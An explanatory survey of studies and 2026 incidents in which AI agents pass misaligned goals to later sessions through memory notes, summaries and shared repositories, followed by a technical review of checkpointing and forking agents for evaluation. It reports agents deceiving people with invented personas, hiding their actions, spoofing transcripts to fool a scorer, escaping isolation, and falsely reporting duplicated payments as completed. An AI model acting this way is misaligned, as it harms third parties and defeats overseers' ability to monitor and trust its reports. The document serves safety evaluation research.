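The researchers induced the misalignment with two kinds of prompts. "Unrestricted" prompts stated the goal outright and sometimes hinted that it would have to survive into later sessions. Across ten models, 58% of runs with these prompts succeeded, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Values-only" prompts described what the agent cared about without telling it to pursue or save the goal. With these prompts, 18% of runs succeeded, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An eleventh model, Claude Fable 5, also passed on a goal in at least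 one scenario, but the averages exclude it because its provider's filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios.

The main control replaced the first session's prompt with a neutral one and kept everything else, including the freedom to write notes. None of these runs ended in the harmful action. In one scenario, the evidence clears a bank customer of fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the customer's account in seven of eight runs under each of the two misaligned prompts, but in none of the eight control runs. Only the memory connects the sessions, so its contents must have made the difference. Das and colleagues also ran a comparison with an empty memory, but only to judge whether the second agent hid what it had done. With the unrestricted prompts, the agent left the harmful action out of what it told the user in 53% of successful runs.

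These rates don't estimate how often deployed agents do this. For each model and scenario, the researchers ran an automated search for a system prompt that produced the behavior, then measured the rate with the best prompt it found. They claim only that the behavior can occur, and they note that a model trained into misalignment might behave differently from one prompted into it. Even the values-only prompts can suggest writing notes. One describes an agent that keeps working notes on what its environment permits, because it expects to meet similar environments again.

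The experiment is more informative about what happens once a bad note exists. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the one where the first agent left the note and the one where a second agent could act on it. Memory grew substantially in eight of the combinations, and in five of those eight the second agent still took the harmful action almost as often as at the start. It did so less often in the other three, which had the most harmful goals. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the note as malicious during the eleventh session and added a warning, after which later agents ignored the goal.

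However, the sessions in between could add to the memory but not delete from it. The systems in AgingBench that rewrote their memory lost as much as 97% of the facts they had held, and such rewriting might also have erased an unwanted goal or Gemini's warning. How long misbehavior lasts may therefore depend as much on the design of the memory as on the model.

A goal could also pass from one model to another through a note. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a colleague's branch of code in two of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. This was one of twelve combinations in which the second model misbehaved more often with another model's note than with its own. In most of them, the second model nearly always acted on a note that the researchers planted directly, so it had misbehaved less on its own because it was less likely to write such a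 note. Testing the second model alone would understate the risk of giving it the first model's memory.

Das and colleagues also tried two defenses on 156 combinations of model and scenario. Without any defense, the goal carried over in 71% of runs. When another language model screened each note before storage, this fell to 34%. The screening model was given only the note's text, which often isn't enough to tell a sound conclusion from a bad one. When the researchers removed the memory tools but let the file system persist, the first agent wrote the goal to a file in 74% of sessions, but only 11% of runs ended in the harmful action, mainly because the second agent had to find and open the file while doing other work.

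### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, something similar happened without a planted goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge that asked them to find protected data in a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent.

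That activity began when the agent searched the internet for words related to the challenge and found an open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that puts these events on a 34.5-hour timeline.

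The harness compacted the context during such long runs, and Das and colleagues cite the incident as a case of misaligned goals persisting through compaction. A summary may have carried the plan forward, or the model may have come up with the same plan again because it still had the same task and internet connection.

Agents also left information for later runs. According to Willison, the agent left a fake message for the next AI agent, stating that the project had approved the code. AISI also found that one agent posted public offers to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

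Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 11% to 35%. But if an agent in one run used something left behind by an agent in another, the runs weren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

Several explanations for the misbehavior don't involve accumulated state. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward misbehavior, though some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and given no instruction to avoid deceiving people. A fresh copy of the agent would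 have faced the same conditions at its first step. AISI also can't say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its targets were real.

### Editing the summary

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) later tested part of this directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the transcript of the most serious run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, compacted it with the same process as the original evaluation, and edited the summary. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A tool simulator, a language model with no internet access, simulated the environment by producing the results of Mythos 5's tool calls.

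The edits supplied facts the agent had lacked or misjudged, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said in separate questioning that the attack would do real harm and was out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain the behavior.

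An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is clear. This suggests that a model's behavior could depend heavily on whether compaction preserves a single line. AgingBench's results are a reason to worry that it may not, although the researchers point out that such a rule would often be in the system prompt, which compaction doesn't change.

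Given the same inherited material, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued an attack that Mythos 5 had begun. Opus 5.5 never did. The researchers think this is partly because it recognized more often that it might be in an alignment test. The other models' rates are far above the 7% at which Mythos Preview continued planted sabotage in AISI's earlier study, but the scenarios differ too much for a direct comparison. The attack here served the assigned task, whereas sabotage works against it.

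The experiment doesn't isolate the summary's contribution, because every version kept the history leading up to the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran models through 100 newly written scenarios and saw similar attacks, so the original history isn't necessary for the behavior. An evaluator could measure how much the plan in the summary contributes by comparing forks that have the full summary with forks whose summary keeps the technical findings but omits the plan.

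### Where a later agent can pick things up

In a second incident from the same month, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were also supposed to be fully isolated from one another. But according to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared repository of software packages and turned it into a message board, though nobody had intended it as memory. As in AISI's case, many of the agents had been given an impossible task by mistake.

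| Channel | How a later model comes to read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction summary | The harness puts it in the context in place of earlier steps | OpenAI models wrote unauthorized instructions into their own summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes, in reports that Das and colleagues cite |
| Persistent memory | The harness loads it at the start of a session | The instruction to delete the wiki folder |
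| Files and code repositories | The model finds and opens them during other work | Goals that agents wrote to files after losing their memory tools |
| Shared services | Agents on different tasks use the same system | OpenAI's package repository |
| Messages | Another agent or a person receives them | The fake message about the code's approval |
| Public web pages | Any agent with internet access can find them | The accounts and instructions that later agents reused in AISI's tests |

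Web pages and messages to outsiders are external state, so they may have changed since the snapshot when a forked agent depends on them. If a company wipes an agent's memory after an incident, these pages and messages will remain.

### Can a benign model go wrong in use?

Researchers at Redwood Research have argued that testing before deployment isn't enough, because a model that is benign at release may acquire bad goals in use and spread them. Part of their argument is about scale. If one session in a million produces an unwanted goal, a developer who tests 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If customers then run ten million sessions, it will happen about ten times.

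If an affected agent writes its goal where other agents will read it, even a few bad sessions can matter, because the number of affected sessions then depends on how the goal spreads as well as how often it arises. Let *R* be the average number of further sessions that each affected session directly affects. If *R* is below one, each session where the goal arises independently leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) affected sessions, including itself. That average is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above one, the goal can keep spreading until someone intervenes or there are no more agents for it to reach. Tests on isolated copies with empty memories provide no information about *R*.

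OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lends the conclusion some support. It reports that staff who used a long-running model internally saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access. But these failures needn't involve acquired goals. A model with a fixed tendency to overstep after hours of work would also pass a short test, and longer tests would be enough to catch it.

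The argument is weakest in explaining where a harmful goal would come from in current models. Das and colleagues write that current safety-trained models don't generally pursue the goals in their scenarios, so they had to use prompts to make the agents misaligned. Their neutral agents could write any notes they liked and never passed on a harmful goal. In the incidents at AISI and OpenAI, agents arrived at harmful plans without being prompted to, but those plans served the task they were working on, so an agent with a different task would have less reason to adopt them.

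It is also unclear how well such goals would spread. Das and colleagues measured whether a later agent acted on a note, not whether it wrote further notes for others, so their rates aren't values of *R*. Some agents recognized a harmful note and warned their successors. More harmful goals were also passed on less often (48%) than merely undesirable ones (68%). Das and colleagues also summarize earlier work on ideas that spread through persuasion between agents, in which a short warning in the system prompt gave almost complete immunity. They expect a goal in an agent's own memory to be harder to defend against, because the agent treats the memory as a trusted record of its earlier work.

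Developers can also include some of this accumulated state in their tests before release, by giving a new model memories its predecessor built up in real use or by running many agents in a shared environment. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. But it could write those evaluations only after staff had encountered the failures in use.

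## How a running agent's state is saved and copied

An evaluator who wants to restore a lost fact in half the forks, or delete a plan from half the summaries, first needs a snapshot whose parts are consistent with one another. Programmers call taking such a snapshot checkpointing. Several research groups published checkpoint systems for AI agents in 2026, mostly so that an agent can try several solutions from one starting point, recover from a crash or debug a failed run. Evaluators have different needs. They can usually wait a second for a copy, but it must be complete and unable to affect the original.

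### A checkpoint in order

To save the billing agent just after step 140, the harness first has to wait until no tool call is half finished. If it saves while a command is still rewriting a settings file, the snapshot may hold half the file, and the context won't yet include the command's result. A fork would then start from a state in which the original agent never chose an action. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) describes a sandbox (an isolated environment where an agent's commands run) that saves only after the agent's process has finished its action and gone idle.

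A good time to save the agent's state is while it waits for the model's response. The last tool result has arrived, the next action hasn't been chosen, and the agent's process is idle. DeltaBox takes an average of 10.83 milliseconds to save and does so during this wait, so the agent loses no time. Saving before the response also lets an evaluator have each fork send its own request to the model and get its own next action. If the harness saves just after the response, every fork may begin by carrying out the action the original had already chosen. Other programs may still be running during the wait. The billing agent's test database is one of them, so the checkpoint has to freeze it too.

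The agent's state also includes the conversation and the harness data, such as any undelivered messages and the agent's remaining budget. These are often stored outside the sandbox. When Dong and colleagues connected DeltaBox to LangGraph, a framework for building agents, LangGraph kept the agent's logical state on the host computer and DeltaBox kept only the files and processes. An evaluator using this kind of setup has to save both parts at the same step.

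The harness then saves the files and the memory of running programs. Memory includes data that is never written to disk, such as the variables in an open Python session or a terminal's current folder. It also holds references to open files, so the files and memory must be saved from the same moment. Dong and colleagues point out that restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have since changed. DeltaBox pauses the agent's process while it saves both, and makes a checkpoint available only once it is complete, so a crash partway through can't leave a partial snapshot that could be restored.

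A snapshot rarely includes the model's weights, which usually sit on a provider's servers. The evaluator therefore has to record which model produced the run, along with the sampling settings and the versions of the harness and its tools. If the provider later updates the model behind the same name, the forks will run on a different model. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), for example, each report on a test with a real model includes the model's identifier, the settings for timeouts, retries and prompt caching, and the exact version of the source code.

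Finally, the evaluator restores the snapshot in an environment that cannot access the original's files or accounts. The restored agent should do nothing until every part of the snapshot has been restored. DeltaBox, for example, sends the agent no commands until both its files and its process are ready.

### Sharing data until something changes

Most of an agent's state stays the same from one step to the next. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues analyzed, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Copying everything each time would waste time and space, so most of the new systems use copy-on-write, in which copies share data until one of them changes it.

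The system manages memory in blocks called pages, typically four kilobytes each. When it makes a fork, it gives the fork and the original the same pages and marks them all read-only. If either run tries to write to a page, the processor interrupts it, the system copies that one page, and the run writes to its own copy while the other run keeps the old page. For files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top to collect new ones. To return to an earlier state, it selects an earlier stack of layers, which takes a fraction of a millisecond no matter how many steps ago that state was.

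In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory this saves. Their system, built at NVIDIA, copies a whole running container. They copied Innovus, a commercial chip-design program, with two designs loaded, and compared the copies' total memory use with that of the same number of separately started instances.

| Chip design | Running copies | Memory saved just after copying | Memory saved after further work |
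|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane133 | 2 | 37% | 31% |
| Ariane133 | 6 | 70% | 56% |
| BlackParrot | 2 | 38% | 24% |
| BlackParrot | 6 | 72% | 34% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 31% to 72%, which leaves out the lowest figure. Much of the variation comes from the number of copies. If *n* copies share everything, they need the memory of one, so the saving can't exceed 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50% for two copies and 83% for six. The rest depends on how much of their memory the copies change. The further work here was two sets of checks and three rounds of edits. Forks of the billing agent that each ran for an hour could change more of their memory and save less.

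### What each system copies

The systems differ most in where they draw the boundary of the state.

| System | What it copies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands' conversation fork | The events, the agent's configuration and metadata about the workspace | The memory of running programs |
| DeltaBox | The agent's processes and the files in the task's folder | The operating system's kernel, the network proxy and files outside that folder |
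| Waypoint | Files, processes and the terminal session | Remote services |
| TimeTravelContainer | All the processes, memory and files in a container, and its internal network state | Everything outside the container, which may include the harness |
| Agent libOS | Messages, the agent's stored objects, its tools, its permissions and its pending actions | Active background tasks, the state of outside services, and the agent's effects on files |

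OpenHands gives a forked conversation its own ID and leaves it idle. Once someone starts it, it continues with the full history. A developer working locally can also give the fork a different model or set of tools, which makes it convenient to compare how two models would continue a conversation. But according to Guo, Zhang and colleagues, copying the container OpenHands works in requires stopping it, saving its files and restarting it, which discards whatever was in memory. The billing agent's fork would therefore lose its running test database.

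DeltaBox copies a running agent by having its process duplicate itself. The duplicate stays frozen in memory as a template for later copies. In the background, a Linux tool called CRIU writes the changes to disk as a backup. But the duplication copies only one thread, so an agent that has several threads or is running other programs has to be restored from the CRIU backup.

The bigger problem for an evaluator is that DeltaBox runs all the copies of a task inside one virtual machine, where they share the files outside the task's folder. If the billing agent's test database kept its data outside that folder, restoring step 140 at step 150 would combine the database's memory from step 140 with its data from step 150. Twenty forks would also write to the same data files, so one fork's actions could affect what another found. That may be acceptable when an agent is searching for a bug fix, but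 it makes a count of how many forks misbehave much harder to interpret.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built Waypoint, which adds the terminal session to the files and processes saved in a snapshot. Waypoint keeps one terminal open across commands. Opening a new one for each command would lose the current folder, the variables the agent has set, and the jobs it left running in the background, all of which agents that work by typing commands rely on. Users can run Waypoint through StateFork, a common interface that also works with older tools such as Docker and Podman, so they can run the same agent with snapshots that save different amounts of its state.

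DAPLab made such a comparison on TerminalBench, a set of terminal tasks for agents. When the agent ran 20 times from the start and only the best attempt counted, it solved under 30% of tasks after more than two hours. A search method that returned to earlier states did about as well as the 20 separate attempts when it used Docker, which saves only files. It did worse with a Podman setup that saved files and process memory but not the terminal session. With Waypoint, it matched the 20 attempts in under ten minutes and then solved more tasks.

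The Podman result suggests that an incomplete copy can be worse than an obviously limited one. DAPLab says the missing terminal session "confuses the agent", but it also says this setup took longer to save, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. An evaluator could separate them by giving both setups the same number of attempts instead of the same amount of time.

TimeTravelContainer copies the whole container. It builds on gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system and handles it in a separate, ordinary program. Because that program keeps the complete list of processes, open files and internal connections, it can duplicate them without administrator rights or changes to the computer's real operating system. This could matter to a company that wants to fork an agent on an employee's laptop. For agents that use a graphical desktop, *TClone* (2026)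 copies the whole workspace in a similar way and leaves the original to the person using it.

Agent libOS works at a higher level. It manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs, and it saves its own records of them rather than the contents of a machine. It treats restoring and forking differently. If the model has chosen an action that the system hasn't yet carried out, the checkpoint includes that pending action, but a fork deliberately drops it, so the forked agent has to ask the model again. An evaluator estimating *p*(*s*) would usually want this fresh draw. An evaluator who wants to know what this particular agent was about to do can find the pending action in the checkpoint, since the fork may choose something else. The system also rechecks a fork's permissions, so the fork may be able to do less than the original could.

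### How fast copying is

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with other ways of saving and restoring agents during searches for fixes to real software bugs. E2B and CubeSandbox save whole virtual machines.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and rerunning the recorded commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |

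The figures for DeltaBox apply when the frozen template is still in memory. If it isn't, restoring from the backup takes 9.29 milliseconds. Keeping every template increased memory use 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, but DeltaBox can limit how many it keeps.

These differences matter most to a search that repeatedly returns to earlier states. In 12 recorded searches, saving and restoring took 42% of the total time with E2B and 46% with CubeSandbox, but only 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. The differences matter much less to an evaluation, because restoring twenty forks with E2B would take about nine seconds in total, which is negligible if each fork then runs for an hour. E2B can also put each fork in its own virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox is fast partly because its copies share one. For an evaluation, the better isolation is usually worth the slower restores.

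Taking a virtual-machine snapshot pauses the deployed agent until the save finishes. Dong and colleagues cite E2B's own figure of about four seconds per gibibyte of memory. At that rate, a machine with eight gibibytes would pause for about half a minute, long enough for some connections to time out. The one-second average in the table is for snapshots that save only the changes since the previous snapshot.

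TimeTravelContainer's best-known result is that it copies a running tool 84.1 times faster than saving the program's work to disk, starting a second copy of the program and loading the work into it. This result is for the smaller of two chip designs, where the time fell from 86.5 seconds to 1.03. For the larger design, it fell from 185.7 seconds to 3.01, a factor of 61.8. Loading took most of the time in the slower method, so a program that starts quickly would benefit less. With a second program, KLayout, ten rounds of checking and repair ran about twice as fast on small designs and eight to ten times as fast on large ones. These figures compare TimeTravelContainer with restarting a slow program, not with another system that copies running programs.

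Zhang makes no claims about the speed of Agent libOS, and DAPLab reports task success but not save times, restore times, or memory use.

None of these groups measured whether a copied agent behaves as the original would have. Dong and colleagues ran 61 checks on DeltaBox's file system, all of which passed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that KLayout produced the same layouts, error reports and verdicts in a copied container as after a normal start, but they replayed fixed commands and ran no language model. DAPLab's result comes closest because it depends on what agents did after a restore, but it measures only how many tasks they solved, and a copy could solve as many tasks as the original while behaving quite differently. Such checks are still necessary, because an agent that receives different tool results is likely to act differently, but evaluators also have to test separately whether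 the copy behaves like the original.

### What has to change in the copy

An exact copy of a machine includes some things that two running agents shouldn't share. The least obvious is the random seed, a stored starting value from which many programs produce their random numbers. A snapshot of memory includes the seed, so every fork may get the same supposedly random results.

Suppose the billing service's test suite runs its tests in a random order, and one order in four makes a test fail. The agent disables a failing test 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the tests alone, so overall it has a 10% chance of disabling a test in any run. If twenty forks each draw their own order, an average of two will disable a test, and the chance that none does is 12%. If all twenty inherit the same seed and so the same order, there is a 75% chance that no test fails in any of them, in which case the evaluator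 would see twenty clean runs and conclude that the risk was low.

Keeping the saved seed is sometimes better, though. The original agent will continue with that seed, so forks that keep it are better for predicting what this agent will do next. New seeds are better for estimating the risk from states like this one, and an evaluator can run some forks of each kind.

Forks usually don't share the model's randomness, because the provider's servers sample the words anew for each request. But TimeTravelContainer can also copy a container with a language model running inside it. The snapshot could then include the random state used to choose the model's words, and the forks could produce identical text until their inputs differed.

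A delay between saving and restoring an agent can cause problems. If an evaluator takes a snapshot on Tuesday and restores it on Friday, the agent's logins may have expired and its timers may all go off at once. The agent may also notice the missing days, which could make it suspect a test. Setting the fork's clock back to Tuesday keeps the clock consistent with the agent's context, but real services would still treat the logins as expired. Setting the clock back therefore works best when everything the fork can reach is also a copy or a simulation.

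A network connection can't continue in two places. The billing agent has one login session on the staging server, and that session is meant to carry one stream of messages. If two copies of the agent both used that session, their messages would conflict. In DeltaBox, a separate program called the network proxy holds the agent's connection to the model, so a copy of the agent's process doesn't include one end of an open connection. If a response arrives during a checkpoint, the proxy keeps it until the agent resumes. After a restore, the agent can send the request again. The fork has to replace its other connections with new ones, preferably to substitutes for the real services.

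Each fork also needs its own ID, or the harness may mix its logs, notes and charges with the original's. Agent libOS and OpenHands both assign a new one. The evaluator should change only the identifiers that the surrounding software uses. If the computer's name or the agent's username also changes, the fork will find that its notes no longer match the machine it is running on.

A fork should keep some of the original agent's counters. OpenHands resets a fork's cost and token statistics by default, though developers can choose to keep them. If the harness shows an agent how much of its budget is left, the reset could change its behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, during the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, some agents recruited others for experiments that were likely to make the recruits fail their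 own tasks. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and several volunteers reasoned that they had little to lose, so a fork with a full budget might have refused.

### Rebuilding the state from logs

An evaluator who has no snapshot can try to rebuild the state from the run's logs. Logs take little space and cover steps where nobody saved a snapshot. After an unexpected incident, they may be all that is left. The usual method, which Shen and colleagues used, is to repeat the recorded commands in a clean environment.

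Rebuilding the state this way is slow, as the last row of the table of times shows. Repeating commands took 51% of the 14.2 seconds that Dong and colleagues measured, and restarting the agent and reloading its data took 45%. The time grows with the number of steps, so rebuilding the state of an agent that had worked for three weeks could take far longer. The rebuilt state may also be wrong, which is why Shen and colleagues had to discard about a quarter of their runs.

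Snapshots and logs can be combined. DeltaBox has an optional setting that skips the full snapshot after commands that only read files, which made up 77% of the checkpoints in one test. To restore such a step, it loads the nearest earlier snapshot and repeats the read-only commands run since then, so it doesn't repeat any command that changed files. A deployed agent could use a similar method, with a full snapshot every hour and a log of the steps in between, but the evaluator would then have to repeat some commands that change things.

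Any method that uses logs needs them to be accurate and complete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that many of the logs from the OpenAI incident were inaccurate or incomplete. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, so some looked for ways to falsify the transcripts.

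At least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, where the record doesn't show what happened. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some cases. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". An evaluator who repeated the command would notice the mismatch. But the agents also found a way to run a different command from the recorded one. An environment rebuilt from the record would then lack the hidden command's effects, and if the recorded output looked plausible, nothing would reveal the gap. All the spoofing that METR found was small in scale and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases.

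Missing records were more common than false ones. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' shared message board and looked for the actions that had produced them. It found the exact tool call for 93. For six more, it found only the agent or script that had probably produced the message. METR concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate these from moments when an agent happened to see the time.

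Some of the gaps arose when an agent's container reset. The reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier point and removed everything since then from its transcript, but the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages it had written but didn't remember sending. An evaluator who rebuilt that agent from its transcript would restore its memory correctly but not its surroundings, because the transcript no longer showed the agent posting those messages.

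These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, because most agents have no reason to falsify their records. But evaluators will often want to fork runs where something went wrong, and the records of those runs may be the least reliable.

Saving the live state would have avoided some of these problems if the snapshot had covered enough. The agents had broken out of their containers and interfered with the system that ran their tool calls. A copy of the container alone would have missed that interference, but a copy of the surrounding virtual machine should have included it. The fork's tool results would then be as unreliable as the original's, so the evaluator would have to observe the fork's actions from outside the machine. Agents commonly edited the log files inside their containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. A harness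 should likewise save the conversation context from outside the sandbox.

Even a complete snapshot would have been of limited use to METR. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. METR could read what those agents had done but could not rerun the model from any point in their work.

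## What happens when a copied agent uses outside services

A snapshot can capture everything on the agent's own machine, but not the payment firm, customers and colleagues that the agent deals with. The original and its forks have to share this external state because only one copy of it exists. A fork with live access can cause the harm that the evaluator wants to measure, but without access it runs into errors that the original would never encounter, and may behave differently because of them. Williams and colleagues, who faced this problem when testing unreleased models, write that rebuilding the exact external state can be infeasible, and that a model with live access could leak data or damage systems during the test.

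### One debt, two payments

Suppose the billing agent discovers at step 160 that the old code underpaid a reseller by $500. Under its instructions, it must settle such debts through an outside payment firm. The evaluator takes a snapshot while the agent is waiting for the model's response, so no payment appears yet in the agent's context or the firm's records.

The original agent continues, and its model writes a payment call with a newly generated reference number. The payment firm sends the reseller $500. Half an hour later, the evaluator starts a fork. The fork's context still shows the debt as unpaid, so its model also writes a payment call and generates another reference number. Because this number is new too, the firm sends another $500. Both agents acted correctly on the information they had. If twenty forks did the same, the reseller would receive $10,000 too much.

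Payment firms try to prevent duplicate payments with idempotency keys, reference numbers that a service acts on only once. Stripe, for example, returns the original result when a request repeats both the key and the details, but rejects the request if the details differ, as Li explains in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026). If the billing agent had chosen its key before the snapshot, the original and the fork would share it and the reseller would get only one payment.

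But the fork might send its request first. The original would then get a receipt for the fork's payment, or, if the fork had asked for $450, the original's request for $500 would fail. Either way, the test would have interfered with the deployed agent.

### Restoring an agent doesn't recall a payment

An evaluator can't reverse the second payment by restoring the fork, because the snapshot doesn't include the bank's records. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest payee could exploit this. An agent pays Bob $500 and then asks Bob's service for a receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the framework automatically restores it to a point before the payment. The agent pays again with a different ID. Bob now has $1,000, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

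Services that guard against duplicates rely on a retry repeating the original request exactly. Ordinary programs can resend the same request, but a language model writes it again from scratch. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, running in Claude Code, and simulated services, including a bank that checked for repeated IDs. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate transaction, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. An agent that is never restored has no reason to repeat a transaction, so the comparison shows that restoring causes duplicates but doesn't isolate the effect of the new ID. Restoring agents that already had the transaction's ID in their context would isolate that effect.

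A snapshot also copies one-time approvals. Suppose an agent gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data and deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data. In the experiments, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Such a list protects the customers, but if a fork uses the approval first, the service will refuse the original agent.

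A survey of 12 agent frameworks found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in every one. None ensured that an outside action would happen exactly once.

### Why checking first isn't enough

An agent can look for an existing payment before it sends one. Li measured how well this works in 25,930 episodes with nine models and simulated services that failed in various ways. When a request went through but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, created a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models did so in 56%.

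Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this problem. A request that times out may be lost, or it may still arrive later. Until a late request arrives, every check gives the same result as if it were lost. An agent that eventually retries lost requests will therefore also retry one that is delayed long enough, and the action will happen twice. Waiting before retrying prevents this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

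Unfinished requests to outside services affect when to take a snapshot. A harness may be idle, and seem safe to copy, while a payment request that timed out is still being processed. The original and a fork could then each check for the payment, find nothing and retry, resulting in three payments.

Most forks are less able than Li's agents to avoid duplicate payments, because nothing in their context suggests that a payment may already exist. Idempotency keys are a better defense. In Li's tests, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every action that changed something accepted a key. A key helps with forks only if all the copies use the same one. The harness could derive it from something that exists before the snapshot, such as an invoice number.

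Evaluators also can't rely on the fork to report a duplicated action. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action.

### Replaying an action or forking from it

Zheng and colleagues propose a safeguard called ACRFence that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, with the same recipient and amount but a new ID, ACRFence returns the recorded response instead of sending the call, which the researchers call replay. If the meaning has changed, for example because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier record, and requires an explicit fork with its own branch ID. If the agent tries to reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns it first.

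The researchers have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack. Its replay rule would suit an evaluation, because the fork would get the same response as the original without a second payment. Its fork rule would need to change so that declaring a new branch doesn't give a call live access, since the evaluator may be looking for a harmful call, such as an attempt to pay the $500 into a stranger's account. Showing the fork an earlier call that it doesn't remember making could also reveal the test.

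### What an exact check can guarantee

Zheng also led the paper with the school laptop example. In it, Zheng and colleagues prove exactly when software can safely fork an agent's run, restore it or merge two branches, given a policy on which actions are allowed and in what order. Their checker starts from a record of what has already happened and lists every way the task could still finish. It removes those that break the policy, then repeatedly removes any that could leave a required outcome with no permitted way to finish, until no more need removing. If any remain, the change is safe, and they include every safe way to proceed. If none remain, the checker returns a proof that no set of rules could make the change safe.

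The repeated removal matters because two plans can each be safe alone but not together. Suppose a company allows a normal software release, with approval before deployment, and an emergency release, with deployment first and a report afterwards. If a workflow has to keep both options open, the checker rejects the combination, because allowing deployment as the first step would leave the normal release without its prior approval, and blocking it would make the emergency release impossible.

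The checker needs four kinds of information: the structure of the task and its required outcomes, which calls refer to the same action, what the software has already authorized, and which rules apply to calls made during the change. The researchers prove that if any one of these is missing, the checker cannot distinguish some safe cases from unsafe ones. A transcript alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a fork is safe.

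If the billing agent and its fork worked in parallel under this scheme, their two payment calls would count as one action. The first call would create the authorization and the second would reuse it, so the reseller would get $500 only once. But the fork could still be the one that pays. The scheme also allows forks to be alternatives, meaning that only one can proceed. In that case, the first copy to act disables the other's calls, so a test fork could stop the deployed agent. These rules suit branches that share a task, but an evaluation needs the original to continue as if the fork didn't exist.

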